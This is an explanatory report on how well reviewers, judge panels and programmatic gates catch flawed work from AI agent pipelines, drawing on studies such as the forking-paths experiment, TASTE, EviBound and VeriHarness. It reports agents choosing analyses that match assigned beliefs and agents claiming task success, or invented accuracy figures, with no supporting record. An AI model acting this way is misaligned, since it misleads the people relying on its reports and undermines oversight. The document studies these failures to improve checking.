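Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyse four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph giving it a belief about the answer, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but was not told to reach a particular result. It then tried ten statistical models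 in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 for its report. With 20 agents for each of the two opposing beliefs on each question, the study produced 160 reports.

The agents tended to report results that matched the views they had been assigned. Those assigned a favourable view of immigration tended to report that it increases support for welfare, while those assigned an unfavourable view tended to report that it reduces that support. The average gap between the two groups' results was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the two groups still disagreed, but by less.

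The agents logged every model they tried, so Miao and colleagues could follow how this happened. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as each decided what to try next. Two agents on the immigration question both started with a simple model that gave a slightly negative effect. The agent with the unfavourable view read it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to adjust for them. Both reactions are defensible. The gap widened further when the agents chose which result to report.

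How the analyses measured immigration was particularly influential. Those using the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those using the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Agents with the favourable view used arrivals more often.

### What the reviewers saw

For each of the 160 analyses, GPT-5.4 reviewed a summary of the outcome, sample, variables and statistical method. It checked for major methodological errors, meaning errors serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. It found none in 137 analyses (86%). Pass rates were similar for the two sides of each question.

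Human reviewers reached a similar overall figure. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field made 120 judgments on 40 of the analyses, three for each, without knowing that agents had written them. At least two of the three reviewers found no major error in 31 of the 40 analyses (78%).

The individual verdicts give less support than the totals do for concluding that about four in five of these analyses were sound. GPT-5.4 and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). If GPT-5.4 passed 86% of those 40 as well, two reviewers passing analyses at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). Miao and colleagues use a measure of agreement designed for cases where most items pass. By that measure, agreement between GPT-5.4 and the human majority was moderate, at 0.52, and agreement among the human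 reviewers was only 0.30. The reviewers may have been right that most of the analyses were acceptable, but they agreed little on which ones weren't.

Neither kind of reviewer, nor a better one, could have detected the selection from the summary, which described only one of the 100 analyses. A pass means that the chosen method was acceptable, and an analysis with the opposite conclusion could also pass.

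The hospital could have this problem even if it gave its agents no beliefs. Suppose it wants to know whether a new ward has shortened patients' stays. The statistics agent has to decide whether to count patients who died, how to treat transfers to other hospitals, and whether to compare averages or medians. If the request mentions that the hospital is proud of the new ward, the agent may try different choices until the result shows shorter stays. The reviewer would then see only that one comparison, find it reasonable, and pass it.

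### Comparing a result with the results nobody reported

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the reasonable analyses of the same data. They call the measure the m-value. Let A be an analysis drawn from a distribution Π of acceptable ones, T the result it gives on the data D, and t₀ the reported result. Then

m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

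The m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme, whereas a p-value measures how often the same analysis would do so on other data.

For the immigration question, the researchers ran agents with favourable, unfavourable and neutral views and collected more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed quality control and review. A reported result would have an m-value of 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03, if 66 of those analyses had results at least as extreme on the same side. One human analysis had an m-value of about 0.03. It found a negative effect many times larger than its statistical uncertainty, but hardly any other acceptable analysis found one as strong.

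Of the results the human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Among the statistically significant results, the share was 40%. All the analyses together cost about $100, so a smaller version would be affordable in a pipeline that produces an important result. The statistics agent would run several times with different reasonable choices, and the reviewer would see the spread of results as well as the chosen figure.

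A result can have an ordinary m-value and still be wrong, because all the analyses start from the same data. In the hospital's case, every analysis would leave out the same 100 patients. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents produce and which ones the reviewer accepts. When Miao and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents from another company, the new m-value fell on the same side of 0.05 as the original for 93% of the human results.

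The conclusion can also outrun an acceptable analysis in a more ordinary way, when a study was too small to find an effect and the writer reports that there is none. VERITAS guards against this with a fixed rule that no agent can argue with. The rule uses the p-value, the direction of the effect and the study's power, which is the chance that it would detect the smallest effect anyone would care about:

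| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p is below 0.05 and the effect goes in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p is below 0.05 and the effect goes the other way, or p is at least 0.05 and power is at least 80% |
| Underpowered | p is at least 0.05 and power is below 80% |
| Invalid | The data can't test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

Stoffl and colleagues give the example of a comparison with 13 patients and a power of 38%, where a result of "no significant difference" would be almost uninformative but a report could easily present it as a refutation. On a bank of 64 hypotheses about heart and brain scans, the system's final verdicts were right for 81.4% of the testable ones with frontier models and 71.2% with small local models. Those scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much its Critic agent contributed. The rule that assigns the labels also doesn't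 check how the p-value was obtained. If the statistics agent tried 100 models and kept the best, the label will be "supported".

### Judging whether research is worth doing

Some pipelines ask a reviewer to judge the value of work as well as find errors. A2P-Vis, for instance, scores findings for depth as well as correctness, and research agents have to choose which of several ideas to pursue. These judgments are harder to check than errors, which usually have a witness, in Marro and colleagues' sense, that a second reader can check. No single sentence shows that one proposal is less valuable than another, since its value depends partly on a forecast of what the work will find and whether anyone will need it.

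*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a model has to say which proposal a particular researcher preferred. In every pair, that researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher and was strongly confident after the discussion.

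The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other work. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would also be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to think for longer, and improved in the same way when it scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply lucky.

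Baig and colleagues found two biases in how models compare proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on this, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Reviewers in a pipeline nearly always see the original request, so they may well also favor output that follows the request closely over output that is better on its merits.

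The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a clear gap in scores raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreements were substantive, and others came from misreading the text. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, which seems fair.

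*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of a narrower question, whether the method in a proposal is sound. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. This avoids recruiting new judges, but those reviewers had read finished papers with results. Poor execution could therefore lower the label of a good idea, and a reader of the proposal alone could not have foreseen that.

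A reviewer's verdict should therefore depend on faults that somebody can check, such as a missing patient or a figure that the code doesn't reproduce. The reviewer's opinion on whether an analysis is interesting is better kept as a comment. If that opinion could trigger a revise verdict, the hospital's pipeline might use five model calls to redo a correct report because of a preference that could change with the order of the documents.

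## What an approval is worth after several reviews

A developer who releases a report because the reviewer passed it is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The reviewer examined the evidence that shows whether the report is sound.
2. It would have rejected the report if the report had been flawed.
3. Nobody changed the report afterwards.

If all three are true, the report is sound. A program can compare fingerprints to confirm that nobody changed the file. The other two conditions depend on the reviewer, and a developer can only estimate how likely they are to hold.

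A reviewer can pass far fewer failed runs when it focuses on the right evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for agents that operate websites. Such an agent can leave hundreds of screenshots, and an error such as a wrong booking date may be visible in only one. The reviewer writes a list of criteria for the task, scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and then studies the most relevant ones. On two sets of human-labelled runs, it passed 1% and 8% of the failures. WebVoyager's older reviewer, which looks at all the screenshots together, passed 45% and 60%.

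Switching WebVoyager's reviewer to the newer model lowered those figures to 10% and 28%, but the reviewer then also rejected more of the successful runs (44% instead of 24% on one set). Rosset and colleagues therefore credit their design more than the model, although better criteria and better screenshots both contributed. Their reviewer still rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

### Three tries per job

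The claim that the reviewer would have rejected a flawed report is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose 60% of a writer's drafts are sound, and the reviewer passes 30% of flawed drafts and rejects 10% of sound ones. These numbers are invented, but many of the reviewers in the planted-error tests missed more than 30%. Out of 100 drafts:

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54 | 12 | 66 |
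| Rejected | 6 | 28 | 34 |

So 12 of the 66 approved drafts, or 18.2%, are flawed. This share depends on the writer as much as on the reviewer. With the same reviewer, it would be 3.6% if 90% of drafts were sound, and 57.1% if only 20% were.

Now suppose the pipeline allows up to three drafts, each written from scratch, and releases the first one that passes. The reviewer rejects all three in 0.34³ = 3.9% of jobs, so 96.1% of jobs end with an approval. The share of approvals that are flawed is still 18.2%, because each new draft is as likely to be flawed, and as likely to be wrongly approved, as the first. In 1,000 jobs, a single review would approve 660 reports, 120 of them flawed, while allowing up to three drafts would produce 961 approvals, 175 of them flawed.

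The other 3.9% of jobs run out of reviews. Their last draft is one that the reviewer has just rejected, and 28 of every 34 rejected drafts are flawed, or 82.4%. If the program releases those drafts too, the flawed share of everything it releases is

0.961 × 0.182 + 0.039 × 0.824 = 20.7%

Without review, 40% of the output would be flawed. Review cuts that roughly in half, which may well make it worth doing, but anyone who sees that 96% of jobs were approved is likely to overestimate how many are sound.

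The chance of a flaw also grows with the number of steps in a pipeline. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses chains of dependent steps in which a program retries each step until an imperfect check accepts it. If a share q of accepted steps is flawed, and the flaws are independent, a chain of n steps contains at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If a reviewer followed each of the hospital's five agents and 18.2% of approvals were flawed, 63% of jobs would contain at least one flaw, compared with 92% without reviewers.

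### When every draft is flawed

Some jobs can't produce a sound draft, because the brief is impossible or the fault comes from a step before the writer. If the reviewer has an independent 30% chance of passing each flawed draft, it approves 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of these jobs within three reviews. If it always gives the same flaw the same verdict, the figure stays at 30% however many reviews there are.

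| How the reviewer judges the flawed drafts | Jobs approved within three reviews |
|---|---|
| Each verdict is independent | 65.7% |
| Verdicts on the same flaw have a correlation of 0.5 | about 46% |
| The verdict on the same flaw never changes | 30% |

(The middle row assumes that the chance of a pass varies between flaws according to a beta distribution.)

It is fair to assume the reviews are independent when each draft has a new flaw, or when the reviewer's misses are mostly luck, as they might be if it checks a different handful of claims in a long report each time. The assumption that the verdict never changes fits a flaw that survives every rewrite and that the reviewer either can or can't see. The hospital's missing patients are such a flaw, because the report writer can't restore them. A reviewer that compares the total with the original file will reject all three reports, while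 one that reads only the report will probably pass the first.

A reviewer with fixed verdicts passes any given flaw either every time or never, so the 30% is an average over many flaws. The small models that reviewed medical images usually repeated their own mistakes, so their verdicts are probably closer to fixed than to independent.

### When the writer gets useful feedback

In most pipelines, the writer revises the rejected draft using the reviewer's comments instead of starting from scratch. The result then depends on how often revision works. The table compares fresh drafts with revision at the rates Zhang measured for Llama-3.1-70B (35% fixed, 5.4% broken), and with a writer that fixes 80%:

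| After a rejection | Jobs approved | Approvals that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fresh draft | 96.1% | 18.2% |
| Revise, fixing 35% of flawed drafts | 93.4% | 21.5% |
| Revise, fixing 80% of flawed drafts | 98.7% | 14.3% |

With the weaker feedback, revising a rejected draft is worse than starting again. Most rejected drafts are flawed, so a revised draft is sound only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for a fresh one. Revision has to fix about 53% of flawed drafts to do better than starting again. This comparison slightly favors fresh drafts, because a rejection also suggests that the job may be hard, and a fresh draft of a hard job would be sound less than 60% of the time.

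Even the better feedback only reduces the share of flawed approvals to 14.3%, because 12 of every 100 jobs pass the first review with a flaw and the writer never gets comments on a draft that passed. The calculation also assumes that a flaw in a revised draft is no harder to notice than one in the original, which may not be true if the writer has learned what satisfies the reviewer.

### A ceiling on retrying

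Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, prove that there is a limit to how accurate retrying can make a model. If the model produces independent solutions to a task until one passes an imperfect check, its accuracy can't exceed the probability that a passing solution is correct, however much computation it uses. The check can't distinguish the wrong solutions it accepts from the right ones, and more attempts don't change the proportion of accepted solutions that are wrong.

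Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a limited number of attempts. Let a be the probability that a draft is sound and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. With N independent drafts, the probability of ending with a sound, approved draft is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

In the example, a is 0.54 and s is 0.66. The chance of ending with a sound, approved draft is 54% with one draft, 72.4% with two and 78.6% with three, and it can't exceed 81.8% however many drafts are allowed. A writer whose first drafts are sound 85% of the time would do better than this pipeline without any review.

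Stroebl and colleagues observed this with short programming tasks. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task, checked them with the benchmark's ordinary tests, and used a much larger set of tests to find out which were really correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution turned decimals into whole numbers, which the ordinary tests didn't catch because they contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

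The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. This seems to conflict with the constant 18.2% in the example, but the example assumes that all jobs are equally hard. In practice the easy tasks pass early, so the ones left for later attempts are mostly hard, and more of the solutions that pass are wrong. Suppose half the jobs are easy, with 95% of drafts sound, and half are hard, with 25% sound. The average is still 60%:

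| Review at which the draft passed | Flawed, all jobs alike | Flawed, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Second | 18.2% | 34.9% |
| Third | 18.2% | 45.3% |

Overall, 23.7% of the approvals in the mixed case are flawed. A model of easy and hard tasks by Stroebl and colleagues, using the rates they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, implies that the share of flawed approvals rises even more steeply, from about 16% on the first attempt to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. A program should therefore record how many reviews each job needed, and a developer who has time to check only some of the approved work should start with the jobs that needed the most reviews.

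The rise also limits how many attempts are worthwhile. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models Stroebl and colleagues plotted, even though they treated computation as free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. These experiments covered only programming, with a check that never rejected correct work. The ceiling applies to any subject, but only to independent attempts. Useful feedback can raise it by making later drafts better than the first.

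### Stronger writers, same tests

A reviewer's measured error rate goes out of date when the writer model is upgraded. Iyengar reanalysed 17 models' published solutions to the same programming benchmark. The ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, the strongest. Across the 17 models, the tests tended to accept a larger share of wrong solutions from more able models (a rank correlation of 0.97). Presumably weak models make crude mistakes that any test would catch, while stronger models tend to fail in rare cases that the tests leave out.

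Iyengar's result is compatible with that of Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong work that is accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted work that is wrong. Suppose 10% of the weak model's solutions and 90% of the strong model's are correct, and all the correct ones pass. Out of 1,000 solutions from each model, the tests accept about 14 wrong and 100 correct ones from the weak model, and 31 wrong and 900 correct ones from the strong model. So 12% of the weak model's approved solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, even though a wrong solution from the strong model is twenty times as likely to be accepted.

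A stronger writer is still the better choice here, but a reviewer tested on the old writer's work may catch a different share of the new writer's errors.

Recalibrating a reviewer that returns a score can stop it from passing more of a larger model's wrong answers than a smaller model's. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to grade answers to mathematics problems from two sizes of Llama 3.1. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset each pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. Recalibration isn't possible for a test that returns only pass or fail, because it has no pass mark to adjust.

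### Panels of reviewers

Adding reviewers is an obvious way to make an approval more reliable, and the arithmetic looks good if their errors are independent. With the same 30% and 10% error rates as before:

| Panel | Flawed drafts passed | Sound drafts passed | Approvals that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% | 18.2% |
| Majority of three, independent | 21.6% | 97.2% | 12.9% |
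| All three must pass, independent | 2.7% | 72.9% | 2.4% |
| Three that always agree | 30% | 90% | 18.2% |

Real panels fall between independence and complete agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much judges' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

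k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By this formula, any number of similar judges would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

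Whether a panel helps depends on the kind of mistake. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, and compared one call to a random judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so voting made approvals slightly less reliable. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges, and voting made their acceptance more certain. The share of problems that ended with a correct, approved answer hardly changed.

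On the GPQA science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. The share of questions with a correct, approved answer rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer can find out which case applies by running the panel on a small sample of work with known errors.

Requiring every reviewer to pass the work is safer, but it rejects more sound work, which matters most when there is no second attempt. A coding agent given one attempt at each of 492 real software problems solved 32.5% of them. When Iyengar kept only the solutions that a model reviewer scored at 0.5 or higher, the share solved fell to 25.1% because the reviewer had rejected correct solutions.

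Giving each review a fresh context may well keep the reviews from influencing each other, but it doesn't keep them from tending to miss the same flaws. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses fresh contexts to justify treating a judge's calls as independent, and from this derives a bound on the chance of selecting a wrong answer. But if the judge has a 90% chance of passing a particular flaw, a majority of many calls will pass it nearly every time, whatever the judge's average error rate.

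Some ordinary programs have a maximum error rate that holds for every input. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The program picks a random vector v and tests whether A(Bv) equals Cv. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most one half. Two tests reduce that limit to a quarter, and ten reduce it to less than 0.1%. A model judge offers no such guarantee, because it may be confidently wrong about a particular group of inputs.

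### EviBound's gates

A program can check parts of a report, though few reports are as easy to check as a matrix product. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a program catches half the flawed drafts that the reviewer would pass and never rejects a sound one. The share of approvals that are flawed then drops from 18.2% to 10%, which is lower than with a majority of three independent reviewers, and the program is probably cheaper.

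Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, applies this to agents that run machine-learning experiments. Such an agent may report that it trained a model when the training crashed, or claim 94.3% accuracy when the results file contains 76.2%. EviBound refuses to accept a task as complete without a record in MLflow, a program that logs experiments. It has two gates:

- Before the run, an approval gate checks a contract that lists the run's identifier, the files it must produce and the measurements it must log. The gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must all approve the contract.
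- After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow. The run must exist and have finished, and every listed file must be there. If the contract gives a range for a measurement, the logged value must fall within it.

A failed task goes back to the stage that can repair it, with at most two retries per stage. For example, missing files require only new logging, while a crash requires another run.

Chen tested three versions on eight tasks, with one run each and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. Without gates, the agents reported success on all eight tasks but had the required evidence for none, so the reported rate of unsupported claims was 100%. The rate was 25% with only the verification gate and 0% with both gates. The full system took 26 minutes instead of 24.

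The 25% figure is misleading. It comes from two tasks that failed verification, and the paper says the gate correctly blocked both claims. Chen defines an unsupported claim as one that the system marks as a verified success despite missing evidence, so the verification gate alone apparently let none through. Adding the approval gate caught bad contracts before the agents wasted time on them. It also blocked one task that the version without it had completed and verified, which Chen counts as a success.

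The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether that version verified five tasks or six. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but an agent can create the record in one run and fail to in another. The experiment is still decent evidence that a simple query stops an agent from claiming success when no record exists.

Results can pass the gates and still be wrong. In the hospital's pipeline, the cleaner's run finished and its table exists, so a contract that required only a finished run and a file would accept the 900 patients. To catch the loss, the contract would also have to require a recorded reason for every missing row. The 94.3% claim could also pass, because the published algorithm checks whether the logged value is in the agreed range, not whether the report quotes it correctly. A logged 76.2% would pass if the range included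 it.

### VeriHarness and its unresolved claims

Many claims in a report have no simple test, and a reviewer that can only pass or revise has to treat them as either right or wrong. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built VeriHarness, a system for reports, spreadsheets and other office work that can also list individual claims as unresolved.

The system starts with ten attempts at the same task and uses the writer's model as the reviewer. One copy of the model looks for claims on which the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. A second looks for errors in the claims all the attempts share and for requirements they all missed. A third reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt, and decides what to change and what remains unresolved.

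In the paper's illustration, two attempts report a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and one reports it as 120 million. The version history shows that the 100 million figure came from a draft that the company later replaced. All three attempts give the currency as dollars when it should be euros. Only the copy that checks shared claims finds this error, by looking at the source file.

Agreement between attempts was a poor sign that a claim was true. In professional tasks from banking, law and consulting, 34% of the claims that appeared in all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

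Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness improved on a single attempt by an average of 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Majority voting over the same ten attempts gained less than one point with either model. A reviewer with the same files and tools, but without VeriHarness's procedure and written checklists, gained 3.5 points with each model when it could also revise the work.

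VeriHarness was much weaker when the attempts agreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing the best attempt gained 6.1 points when the ten answers differed and 0.6 when they were the same. The copy that checked shared claims never overturned a correct one, but it also failed to overturn many wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues observe that the reviewer tends to stop checking where the writers stopped. In about 70% of the wrong claims it failed to overturn, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

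The evidence comes from files and calculations, but the model selects which claims to check and how to check them, and it interprets the results. The list of unresolved claims therefore includes only those that the model identified and couldn't settle. Errors it didn't check for are missing from the list, so a short list isn't evidence that the rest is right.

Readers may also never learn that a claim is unresolved. VeriHarness keeps unresolved claims in a separate record and puts both possible readings into the finished work only if the format has room. A spreadsheet cell holds one number, so it gets the reading the model selects. If a program passes on the spreadsheet without the record, the guess looks settled. In the hospital's pipeline, the program could copy each unresolved claim into a note beside the figure, or hold the report if the claim affects its conclusion.

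### What a program can't check

A program only tests the conditions that somebody wrote down, and a condition that is too loose gives a pass that looks like evidence.

A genuine record can also contain a made-up result, such as a figure that an agent typed in instead of calculating. A program that recalculates a model's accuracy from its saved predictions would catch a made-up accuracy figure, as long as the predictions are real.

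The sources may also be wrong. If the hospital's admissions system never recorded 50 patients, the file, table, statistics and report can all match and still leave them out. Finding them requires a second source, such as the billing records.

Other questions require judgment, such as whether a difference of half a day is large enough to mention. A program can require the agent to log every statistical method it tried, but somebody still has to decide whether the method it chose was reasonable.

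A single "approved" label doesn't show these differences. The hospital's report could record how each claim was checked. A program checked the count of 1,000 patients against the file and recalculated the averages, but only a model judged the sentence attributing the shorter stays to the new ward. If the 18.2% in the example applied to such judgments, nearly one in five of the sentences the model passed would be wrong.
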